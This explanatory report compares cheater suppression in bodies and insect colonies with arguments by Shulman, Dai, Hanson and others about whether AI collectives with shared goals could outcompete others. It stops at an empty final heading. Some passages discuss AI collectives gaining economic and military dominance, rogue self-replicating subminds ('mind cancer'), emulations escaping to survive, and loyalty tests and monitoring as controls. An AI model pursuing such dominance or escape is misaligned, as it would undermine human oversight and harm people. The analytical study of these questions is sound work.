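# Suppression of cheaters in bodies and insect colonies, and whether shared goals let AI collectives outcompete others

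## Cheating within groups and the major transitions

Cells in an animal body and insects in a colony could gain by reproducing in ways that harm the group, and both bodies and colonies have mechanisms that prevent this. Some writers argue by analogy that a collective of AI systems that all keep one goal could coordinate on a larger scale than a collective whose members' goals drift, and so outcompete it. Others answer that contracts and trade coordinate equally well with fewer resources. This report examines which view is supported by the biology and by experiments on groups of AI agents.

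### What a major transition is

According to the theory of major transitions, large living things arose when units that once reproduced alone began to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Genes probably began as separate self-copying molecules, and now pass to the next generation strung together in chromosomes. The bodies of animals and plants are made of cells whose ancestors lived singly. Honeybees, many ants and the higher termites descend from insects that bred on their own, but now live in colonies where a queen lays most of the eggs and workers raise the young. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) trace this hierarchy from genes through cells and bodies to colonies.

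The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea of major transitions its present form in 1995, with two definitions that do not quite coincide. Their short summary of the theory, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmary and Maynard Smith, 1995), defines a transition as any change in how living things store and transmit information. Their book of the same year defines it as the loss of independent reproduction. The philosopher Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, would keep only the loss of independence, because the wider definition includes events, such as the origin of the genetic code, that did not build a larger unit out of free-living ones. The narrower definition is the useful one for a question about groups.

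*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) counts a group as a new individual only if its members depend on one another and have so little conflict that the group can be treated as a single organism with its own adaptations. Biologists call an insect colony of this kind a superorganism. Honeybees meet both requirements. *Melipona* bees meet only the dependence requirement, since 5 to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeders can still reproduce without helpers. Slime moulds, single cells that gather into a fruiting body in hard times, meet neither requirement.

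According to West and colleagues, human societies do not qualify as a major transition. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) lists societies with language as one, based on large-scale cooperation among non-relatives who negotiate their division of labour. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but human societies are hard to reconcile with the view that large-scale coordination needs the near-total harmony of a body.

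Groups also differ in who joins them. The biologist David Queller called a transition fraternal when the units are relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of a body or the workers of a colony, and egalitarian when they are partners of different kinds, such as the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell. *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* compares the two types of transition. Relatives gain at first from their numbers, and kinship limits conflict among them. Some can stop reproducing altogether because the others pass on the same genes. Partners of different kinds gain from having different abilities. They must all keep reproducing, and mutual dependence, rather than kinship, limits conflict among them.

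Genes in chromosomes are among the unlike partners. A loose gene that copies itself faster than its neighbours can crowd them out of the cell, whereas genes on one chromosome are copied together. Szathmáry describes the chromosome as an institution that mediates conflict. In the model of early cells that he reports, chromosomes spread even though they take longer to copy than loose genes.

### Cheaters, relatedness and policing

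A cheater is a member that gains reproduction or resources at the expense of its group. Cheaters exist at every level of the biological hierarchy. Transposons are stretches of DNA that insert new copies of themselves into the genome. Ågren and colleagues note that they harm their hosts yet make up about half of the human genome. A cancer cell is a cheater in a body, and a worker that lays her own eggs can be one in an insect colony.

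A member that contributes little is not necessarily a cheater, since it may simply do badly. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a study of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, applies the term only to strains that contribute less than normal and also out-reproduce the cooperators in a mixed group by exploiting them. Okasha endorses a similar complaint that microbiology researchers have labelled substances that bacteria release as "public goods" without checking that making them is a burden or that they help anyone.

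A cell's or a worker's "goal" is shorthand for what natural selection favours in it, and implies no intention. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of its genes, through its own offspring or those of its relatives. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke 2023) treats two members as being in conflict when different behaviours would serve each of them best by this measure. Such a conflict can exist without any fighting. Honeybee workers with different fathers, for example, would gain by favouring their full sisters as future queens, but they cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters, so the conflict stays latent.

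Relatedness, written *r*, is how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 0 for strangers, 1/2 for full siblings in most sexual species and 1 for clones. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Between clones, selection therefore favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost, which is why a body that grows from a single cell begins with almost no conflict.

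Policing is action by group members that removes the gain from cheating. Honeybee workers, for example, destroy other workers' eggs. Ågren and colleagues prefer the broader term enforcement, which also covers the machinery a damaged cell uses to kill itself.

Biologists disagree about how much kinship and enforcement each contributed to the major transitions. West and colleagues point out that complex bodies and fully social insects arose only from groups of clones or from the families of strictly monogamous pairs, where there was little competition to suppress, and they treat insect policing as an exception. Ågren and colleagues reply that kinship cannot explain alliances between unlike partners, and that even clonal bodies need defences once mutations appear. Bourke divides the question by stage. The first multicellular bodies were small clones with no conflict to resolve, and cancer became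 a danger only as the number of cells grew. The first insect societies were families, not clones, so they already had conflicts, such as over which female would replace the founding queen. Bourke's account seems the best reading of the evidence, and it separates the problem of starting out aligned from the problem of staying aligned, both of which any large group faces.

### How selection between groups can outweigh selection within them

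A simple calculation shows why groups are vulnerable to cheaters and what can protect them. Take two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and 20 cheaters, the other with 20 cooperators and 80 cheaters. Offspring are the same type as their parents. A cooperator leaves 1 offspring plus the share of cooperators in its group, which gives 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. A cheater receives the same help but gives none, which lets it leave 0.3 more offspring, or 2.1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

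| Group | Cooperators before | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of cheaters | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperators | 80% | 144 | 42 | 77.4% |
| Mostly cheaters | 20% | 24 | 120 | 16.7% |
| Both together | 50% | 168 | 162 | 50.9% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the cooperative group grows to 186 members and the other only to 144. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, propose looking for it in films of bacteria, as a sign of selection between groups that an observer can detect without breaking the groups up. In the experiments described in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, cooperation helped a swarming bacterial colony as a whole, but cooperators lost out to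 their rivals within it.

An equation by the theorist George Price separates the two effects. In the notation of Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, with capital letters for the values of whole groups, it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

Here Z is the share of cooperators in a group, W is the average number of offspring per member of that group, and w̄ and z̄ are the averages of W and Z over the whole population. The change in the population's share of cooperators, multiplied by average fitness, is the sum of two terms. The first, Cov(W, Z), is selection between groups. It measures the tendency of cooperative groups to out-reproduce the others, and in the example it is +0.063. The second, E(W ΔZ), is the average change inside groups, with each group weighted by its fitness. It is −0.048 because cheaters out-reproduce cooperators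 within groups. The sum is 0.015, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.65 gives 0.009, the rise from 50% to 50.9%.

The Price equation describes change but does not predict it. It follows from the definitions of its terms, and some critics have dismissed it as empty for that reason. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) argues that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in full generality, for non-living things as well as living ones. The equation also shows that neither level of selection necessarily outweighs the other.

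Whether selection between groups outweighs selection within them in the example depends on how much the groups differ. Had both groups started with 50 cooperators, the covariance would have been zero and cooperators would have fallen to 45.5%. Had one group consisted entirely of cooperators and the other entirely of cheaters, cooperators would have risen to 60.6%. Relatedness measures this sorting. Frank shows that *r* equals the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. For the groups of 80 and 20, that fraction is 0.36, which is also the gap between the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group (68%) and in the average cheater's group (32%). Hamilton's rule gives the same result as the table. Cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 0.3 and raises the group's total fitness by 1. Since 0.36 × 1 is only a little more than 0.3, cheaters would have increased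 if the groups had been slightly more alike.

Policing reduces the disadvantage of cooperating without changing how cooperators and cheaters are distributed among groups. If group members could remove the cheaters' extra 0.3 without losing anything themselves, cooperators would keep their share within each group and rise to 56% overall. Real policing takes effort or resources, which the example leaves out.

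The example also favors cooperators by letting the better group grow as large as it can. Frank points out that when limited space or food holds every group to about the same output, selection between groups weakens and selection within them dominates. If each of the two groups could send only 100 offspring into the next generation, cooperators would fall to 47%. According to Powers and colleagues, groups in models of this kind also have to break up and re-form every so often, or cheaters eventually take over every group that started with any.

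Critics have long objected that all this is ordinary selection on individuals under another name. The average cooperator leaves 1.68 offspring and the average cheater 1.62, and one can explain the outcome by which individuals each type interacts with, without mentioning group selection. Powers and colleagues accept that any such result must have an explanation of this kind. Gardner goes further and shows that kinship-based and group-based accounts divide the same quantity in different ways, so the decades of argument between them had little substance. The choice of description does not affect whether cheaters spread.

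### AI collectives and their goals

An AI collective is many running copies of one or more AI models working together. The comparison with insect colonies and bodies predates today's AI systems. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do human work. Such software would be easy to copy, and the copies would diverge and deal with one another as a kind of relative. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, meaning groups of emulated minds whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A later talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general and likened the result to social insects and multicellular life.

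Copies of a single model resemble a fraternal group, and a mixture of different models is more like an egalitarian one. But "goal" means different things in biology and software. A cell's goal is shorthand for a fact about selection, while an AI system's goal is the outcome its behaviour is directed towards, which comes from training and instructions and need not involve replication. Two identical copies, the software equivalent of *r* = 1, can therefore still work against each other if, for example, each pursues the interests of a different user.

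Goal fidelity is how faithfully a collective's members and copies keep its goal. It combines agreement, which means that members pursue the same goal at a given moment, and persistence, which means that the collective's goal stays the same across copies, generations and upgrades. A collective can have either without the other. If an update gives every copy the same new goal, the copies still agree, but the original goal has not persisted. Conversely, a collective's overall goal may stay fixed for years while a few members quietly work for something else.

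Price's equation helps to distinguish cheating within a group from errors that all its members share. Cheaters can gain on cooperators inside a group only if the group contains both, so full agreement on goals prevents such gains. But the term E(W ΔZ) covers every difference between a group and its descendants, including copying errors that affect all members alike, which agreement does not prevent.

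The comparison is between goal-preserving collectives, which spend resources to keep their members on one unchanging goal, and drift-tolerant collectives, which let their members' or successors' goals change without spending resources to prevent it, though they may still hold members to contracts. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, reduced the case for goal-preserving collectives to three premises: coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and instilling shared values takes few resources.

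Drift can also have a direction. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, describes the fear that AI systems in fierce competition for resources would lose their original values and all become identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Millidge doubts that competition destroys all values. If it does, a collective that uses resources to keep its original goal will remain at a disadvantage unless better coordination more than makes up for it.

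## The case that shared goals let AI collectives grow larger

Shulman (2010) argues that shared goals would make brain emulations much more productive and much better coordinated. Later writers have made similar arguments about AI-run firms, states and minds.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman expects much of the gain to come from workers who accept being deleted. Human productivity varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom. The operator of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task arrived. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and give its computing power to a new one. If a task took longer than the peak lasted, the operator could save a new state once the emulation had learned what the task required, and split the remaining work among copies of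 that state. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because other members would carry on its aims.

Shulman does not expect such willingness to be rare. Some people already agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. On that view, being deleted may be no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before carries on. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an exact copy appears elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned towards saying the person dies. Even selfishness could lead to a superorganism. An emulation that cares only about its own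 future copies, and about all of them equally, does best by its own standards if those copies also care equally about one another. It therefore has a reason to alter them until they do.

Deletion also limits how far the group's values drift over time. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives, which produces agreement among them. The operator can put some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations and inspect their software as it runs, and the results apply to every other copy at the moment it starts. Experience would gradually change the copies' values, so the group replaces each one with a fresh copy after a limited time.

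Operators could use the same methods to train emulations by mass experiment. They could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, make the best performers the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Some improvements would work only on copies of the original subject, so rivals could not borrow them and the superorganism's lead would grow with each round.

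Of these gains, restraint in reproduction has the closest parallel in biology. A developer of an improved emulation needs to recover the cost of the experiments that produced it. If the emulation copies itself as often as it can, its wages fall to subsistence and the developer earns little. Patents and copyrights might help, but businesses would be far more tempted to pirate emulations than they are to pirate today's software, because labour would make up so much of their costs. Members of a superorganism would hold back from excess copying because they share its aims, so the group would keep the profit without going to court.

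Shulman also describes how superorganisms could enforce treaties. Two powers that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, agree to limit a dangerous technology. Teams with members from both sides inspect each territory. Open-source software protects the inspectors from tampering, their messages are short and public so they cannot contain codes, and each inspector can raise an alarm independently. The teams regularly return to earlier saved states, so they retain no secrets that the other side could use in an attack. Enough such agreements could join many superorganisms into a singleton, a form of world government strong enough to control evolutionary pressures.

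### From a modest edge to dominance

According to Shulman, even a modest gain in productivity could let superorganisms take over a market in workers that anyone can copy. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Wages fall and the price of computing hardware rises until every emulation earns only enough to pay for its own hardware. A new lineage that produces 5% more per machine can then bid the price of hardware up by 2% and still make a profit, while every other emulation that lives on wages runs at a loss. In a less crowded market, the same 5% would only make the lineage somewhat richer than its competitors.

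Frank's point about limited resources does not apply to this market, because the limited supply of hardware does not hold every group to the same output. The hardware goes to the highest bidder, so a small difference between groups decides which survive.

Laws could prevent this within one country, but Shulman doubts they would last. An emulation economy might double in size within weeks, and a country that allowed superorganisms could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Superorganisms would also take greater risks in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could use the spoils of victory to replace the members it lost.

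Shulman acknowledges that the same competition puts a group's values at risk. When any rise in productivity lets a group expand and any lag pushes it below subsistence, groups face pressure to adopt alterations that raise output but might change what they value. Shulman's remedy is a singleton that ends the competition. Until one exists, a superorganism that refuses a risky but profitable alteration could lose to one that accepts it. The case that a subsistence market favours workers who accept deletion is therefore stronger than the case that it favours an unchanging goal.

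### Why firms stop growing

Dai's short post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from the economics of firms. AGI means software that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In many industries, larger companies have an advantage because they spread fixed costs over more sales. Monopolies that merge can also supply each other at cost, which allows worthwhile trades that a mark-up would have prevented. But coordination costs rise faster than headcount, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size.

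Dai traces much of the cost to differences in values. Employees pursue their own interests, managers have to monitor them, and people on both sides withhold information. If every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wants, almost all of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. A government that reached the same conclusion might nationalise its industries, put one AGI in charge and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

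In the comments on the post, Dai gave an example of how shared values save money. A seller can't rely on a buyer to say how much they would pay, because an honest answer would raise the price. Copies of one AGI could trust each other to answer honestly. Loyal workers would also keep secrets. A reader added a passage from *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that an AI with loyal parts would have no unhappy staff for competitors to bribe or hire away.

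Dai thought that AGI collectives could grow larger than Shulman's groups of emulations. The emulations in a group must be copies either of one person, who will not be the best at every job, or of several people, who have different values. Copies of an AGI could learn different specialities and would probably keep the same values. In his 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo expects developers to make many copies of any useful AGI, but warns that members of a collective may have different goals. The collective might then pursue goals less consistently than a single AI of equal ability.

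Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, one of several economic models of the limit on firm size, assumes that information degrades as it passes down through management and that each layer transmits only part of the control exercised above it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies this model to AI. If every manager directs ten people, the fifth layer below the top contains 100,000 workers. If 90% of control survives each layer, 59% reaches those workers, compared with 95% if 99% survives each layer. More faithful managers would therefore allow much larger hierarchies, although *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will also make trade between firms cheaper.

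Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a formula for the best size of a firm. In their worked example, every firm has a coordination score, *y*, which measures how well its members build on one another's work. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

The specialists in the example have a score of 0.75, which makes the best firm size 6. At 0.9 it is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Greater skill at the work itself raises output but doesn't change the best size. Once AI systems pass the threshold, small firms in the model can suddenly give way to a giant one, whose size depends on how much the market will buy. Imas and colleagues offer this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and they think current AI models still coordinate poorly.

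Shared goals are only one part of that coordination score. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations lose efficiency as they grow: people have limited attention and memory, they can't put everything they know into words, and they pursue their own careers. Copies of one model could pass each other their entire working state, which would reduce the losses from limited memory and unspoken knowledge. That advantage comes from identical software, and a collective could keep it even if its goal changed.

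A firm could also grow very large without shared goals. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries from a model in which local managers still respond to their own incentives. AI turns the managers' local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and lets headquarters process more of it. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of that return the manager could obtain alone. If α is 0.2, a multiplier above 1.6 is enough. Giant AI-run firms would therefore be weak evidence for the shared-goals view, since better information could also produce them.

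Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's post for a newsletter, questioned how much of the disadvantage of size comes from differing values. In his experience of large companies, the main difficulty had been that the plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Dai replied that a company of aligned workers could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only where joint action would add value. Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, but Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Hanson had said that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly.

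They also disagreed about whether efficient countries would displace inefficient ones. Shah pointed out that a country with a weak economy does not vanish, so nothing like natural selection acts on countries except in war. Dai answered that such countries would survive but lose influence over the future. He recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

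Selection between firms is also weak today because successful firms cannot copy themselves. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why no exceptional company has cloned itself and taken over every market. Gwern's answer is that companies are made of people, who cannot be copied, and that a company may not even preserve its own culture over time. An AI firm could duplicate its best workers and whole teams exactly. Improvements could then accumulate from one generation of firms to the next, as they do in organisms whose offspring resemble them. Patel is only 25% sure that AI firms will work roughly as the essay describes. He also predicts a worse conflict of interest between AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

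### Empires, bodies and "mind cancer"

In a talk, Millidge applies this reasoning to political power. No ancient empire took over the world, even though conquered land supplies resources for more troops and so should make further conquest easier. Millidge argues that this was because rulers had to act through agents with their own aims. A pharaoh's general might decide to become pharaoh, and an official might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of its own mind and stay in constant contact with it.

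Millidge compares the result to the origin of multicellular life, which increased the possible size of organisms by many orders of magnitude. Minds might grow in a similar way once disloyal agents no longer limit them. They could also become more specialised, just as a liver cell can leave most tasks to other cells while a bacterium has to do almost everything for itself.

A larger mind risks what Millidge calls mind cancer, in which some of the minds inside it begin to reproduce for their own benefit. Alignment would be its defence against this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an economic model by Ely and Szentes with a similar outcome. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines, and some mutants multiply faster than normal. If nobody can perfectly distinguish the mutants from properly working machines, the mutants spread until machines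 make only more machines and people consume nothing. Market prices do not stop them, which suggests that even a collective that relies on trade might need to spend resources on detecting cheaters.

According to Millidge, how well this defence worked would also determine how far a collective could spread. Light takes several minutes to cross a sphere of computers around a star, so a mind of that size might have only one thought every few minutes. A colony at Alpha Centauri, several light years away, would have to make most decisions on its own. If the founders expected its values to diverge too far, they would gain nothing by sending it. This is a strong argument for values that persist over time, because distant copies cannot consult each other often enough to correct their drift.

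Millidge doubts that minds would necessarily merge so completely. They might gather and then disperse, as slime moulds do. Fierce competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Plankton compete for sunlight in an ocean with few distinct habitats, yet many kinds coexist. When one type becomes common, selection favours others that can counter it, and its advantage shrinks.

A merged mind might not keep one goal either. To attract other minds, it would have to offer values they could accept, and its own values would become some combination of theirs. Millidge gives the historical example of liberalism, which let people with different beliefs cooperate, and says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If so, large-scale success does not require everyone to share one goal.

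### The argument as numbered premises

The argument below combines the reasoning of Shulman, Dai and Millidge, who emphasise different steps. The label after each premise shows what kind of claim it is.

1. Large organisations can get more from their resources than small ones, provided that their members coordinate well. (Economic)
2. Coordination costs rise faster than the number of members, which stops human organisations from growing further. (Economic)
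3. Much of that cost comes from members who want different things. (Economic)
4. Copies of an AI can share one goal and still specialise. (About AI)
5. Testing, monitoring and replacement can keep that goal from drifting, at a cost smaller than the gain in coordination. (About AI)
6. Units that suppress conflict among themselves can form much larger and more specialised units, as cells did in bodies. (Biological)
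7. Competition between collectives is strong enough for those that coordinate better to displace the rest. (Economic)

The conclusion is that goal-preserving collectives will grow larger than drift-tolerant ones and outcompete them.

The economic argument could succeed without the biological precedent. Biology is more useful for testing whether suppressing conflict leads to larger and more successful groups, and what drawbacks suppression has.

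The conclusion also goes further than Dai's reasoning supports. Dai's AI workers follow a chief executive, and the company still avoids losses from internal conflict if the executive adopts a new aim, because those savings depend only on agreement among members. The case for goals that persist rests on Millidge's distant colonies and on Shulman's loyalty tests, which stay valid only while copies remain close to the state in which they passed. Even agreement is worth securing only if it coordinates members better than the alternatives, and Hanson replied to Shulman that contracts and trade can provide much of the same coordination.

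## The case that contracts and trade coordinate as well for less

Hanson accepts that creatures who share values coordinate better, but thinks the improvement may be small and that shared values may take a lot of resources to create and maintain. The argument in *Shulman On Superorgs* rests on several independent claims, so some may hold even if others fail.

### Small groups share values more than large ones do

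Hanson argues that, in both the evolution of species and human organisations, successful systems often enforce loyalty and shared values on a small scale but achieve much less of either on a large one. The parts of one animal's brain have more unified values than the members of a family or species do, and a team or firm is more unified than a nation.

Communist states tested this claim on a national scale. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) describe the USSR, East Germany, China, Cambodia, North Korea and Cuba as societies that tried to organise production around general benevolence and failed spectacularly at cooperation. In their view, these societies functioned at all only because they also relied on threats, hierarchy and coalitions. This supports Hanson's claim about people, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because no government could set its citizens' values, whereas a developer can copy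 a model along with its values.

Hanson also argues that even if sharing values is worthwhile, groups should grow only a bit, not enough to span the world. That depends on how much group size increases as coordination improves. In the worked example by Imas and colleagues, raising the coordination score from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the best firm size about tenfold, so a modest improvement could have a large effect.

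### Coordination problems that shared values do not solve

Dai asked Hanson what could make agents with perfectly matched values coordinate poorly, but got no answer. One example would be two rescue boats whose crews both want to save as many swimmers as possible. If they head for the same swimmer, another may drown. Despite their identical aims, the crews still need a message, a rule or a leader to divide the work.

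Shah's doubts in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* rest on a similar distinction, between coordination problems caused by conflicts of interest and those caused by having to move information between parts of an organisation with different knowledge and skills. Explaining a complex plan to every worker could take more effort than it saves. Shah therefore thought that even a company of fully aligned AI systems might be most efficient if its workers only partly understood the plan.

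Shah also objected that the near-independent divisions Dai proposed would survive or fail together, so the company could no longer learn by seeing which independent firms succeeded. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts, and the company could close any division whose losses exceeded its benefits to the rest. Shah thought this was a good point, but had assumed that each division would become a monopoly, which would leave the company with no alternative if one was inefficient.

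Dai's unified company would therefore still use prices and profit accounts, though shared values would make those accounts more honest.

### The cost of keeping many minds alike

Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file. Putting the same file in every part of a large system would then take no more effort than putting a different file in each part. Hanson doubts that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind. As the parts adapt to local conditions, their values may change too.

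Today's language models don't store their values separately, because training adjusts one large set of numbers that produces both their skills and their apparent aims. An exact copy starts with the same values as the original, but keeping those values the same becomes difficult when the copies go on learning from different work.

Hanson expects that finding and removing such differences could be quite expensive. Neither Hanson nor Shulman estimates the expense, but Shulman gives the example of a lineage that produces 5% more per machine. That lineage would lose its whole advantage if it spent more than about 4.8% of its output on testing, monitoring and replacing its members (1.05 × 0.952 ≈ 1). It could spend more and still keep an advantage if its competitors spent heavily on enforcing contracts.

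Loyalty might also reduce ability. Hanson points out that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. Pushing emulations closer to perfect loyalty would therefore probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. This objection applies less to AI systems, because evolution did not shape them around the same trade-off.

Hanson objects that Shulman's safeguard against drift slows innovation. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, the group has to feed what the workers learn back into that mind. But copies adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations. Suppose one copy scores 10 at law and 3 at engineering, another scores 3 and 10, and a third scores 7 at both. The third has the best average, but a group that used it for both jobs would do worse at each than a group that used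 the two specialists.

AI developers can partly avoid this problem by training one model on records of what many copies have learned. They can also keep the specialists separate and benefit from their variety, as honeybee colonies do from variety among their workers. But specialists that continue to learn may develop different values.

In a later addition to *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson concedes that training has an efficient scale, so all the workers who do some range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation. These copies would agree on values more easily and could coordinate a bit better, but Hanson sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. The concession matters more for AI, because a single general-purpose model can already do tasks from many occupations.

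### What contracts can replace

Hanson mainly argues that property rights, contracts and trade can provide, with few resources, most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. Farmers whose land produced too little food have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them without any need for shared values.

Emulations could go further by agreeing, before they exist, to a "life deal" under which a copy starts with certain resources and its life ends when it can no longer pay to continue. Competition would favour minds that accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this requires much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism. Copies of one mind might be less tempted to steal from one another if they shared values, but they would still need property rights to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other minds. Applying the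 same rights among themselves would add little cost.

Life deals could plausibly replace Shulman's willingly deleted workers, but contracts are a poorer substitute in war. No court may have authority over two hostile powers, and a contract to join an attack that will kill 90% of one's own side is hard to enforce because few penalties are worse than taking part.

Trade also loses some value when the parties have different goals because, as Dai points out, buyers may hide what they would pay. Suppose a monopoly can provide a service at a cost of 2 to each of two buyers, one of whom values it at 10 and the other at 5. The monopoly doesn't know which buyer is which and has to charge both the same price. It earns 8 by selling to one buyer at 10, or 6 by selling to both at 5, so it charges 10 and a trade worth 3 never happens. Parties with one shared goal could report their values honestly and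 obtain the full gain of 11, whereas trade yields 8, or 73% of that. But if a second supplier enters and competition drives the price down towards 2, trade yields nearly the full gain, so shared goals help most where monopolies are common.

Hanson would also use contracts to make some values last. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems would always have certain benign values and would create only systems that shared them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thinks the controls this would need are far harder and less safe than contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts because that could undermine the contract law that holds their own society together. This deterrent works only while they still depend on the same law. If they could cancel old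 debts without alarming their trading partners, they would have much less reason to pay them.

### Firms that all maximise profit still have to bargain

A 2021 exchange shows how easily people confuse having similar goals with sharing one. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines companies that automate their management to avoid falling behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a self-sufficient "production web", in which each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry. Regulators can't keep up. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, although no single company or AI system set out to cause this.

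In the comments, Critch used Dai's argument about shared values to explain part of the web's success. The parts of different societies that handle production would cooperate so well with one another that they would together overwhelm the societies they came from.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the companies in the story compete for profit and influence and do not give up profit to help one another, as they would if they all valued total production. A monopoly in the web would charge other companies the most profitable price, and companies would have to bargain over shared infrastructure. For example, he argued, an American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese makers of the same product would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would not favour free sharing.

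Critch answered that highly automated companies would negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But this is successful bargaining, which doesn't require a shared goal, so Christiano's objection seems right about how the companies would coordinate. That doesn't make the production web safe, because companies that trade efficiently with one another could still harm everyone else.

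The two also disagreed about how quickly a small disadvantage matters. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% of its income and one participant saves 95%. He estimated that this participant's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction saved, the share falls by only about 31%. A group that spends a few per cent of its income on preserving its goal, or loses a few per cent through imperfect trade, could therefore survive for a very long time.

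This is far slower than in Shulman's market, where emulations that fall slightly behind can no longer pay for their hardware, because Christiano's participant owns wealth while Shulman's workers live on their wages. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly argues that modest savings and secure property rights could let many of a person's descendants survive alongside richer people with other values. Whether better coordination leads to dominance therefore depends partly on who owns the hardware and whether their ownership is secure.

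### How a drift-tolerant collective might work

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares choosing what kind of robots to build with choosing which immigrants to admit. He argues that people should mainly want newcomers who are capable and obey the law, and that if robots get what they want mostly through voluntary trade, it matters little what they want.

A collective based on this principle might work as follows. An AI agent that needs software tested advertises the job with a price and a deadline. Other agents bid for it, and the winner puts down a deposit. The collective's rules specify what data the winner may use and who settles disputes. If the work is good, the buyer pays and adds a rating to the winner's public record. If the winner cheats, an arbitrator gives its deposit to the buyer, and after repeated offences the collective cuts off the winner's computing power. An agent whose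 goals have changed can finish its contracts, take its property and leave.

Some of this would be harder among AIs than among people. An agent with a bad reputation could return as a new copy with a clean record, so ratings would have to follow the underlying model or its owner. An agent about to leave or shut down has no future business to lose, so it would need to put down a larger deposit or have something else at stake, such as a payment to its successors.

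Eric Drexler has proposed a related system of separate AI services, each specialising in a particular task. Dai expects it to lose to a unified AGI, because services with different aims would have conflicts of interest even while working together to improve AI. Shah agreed that such conflicts were likely, but said the main argument for separate services was that they seemed easier to build.

### Who keeps the enforcers honest

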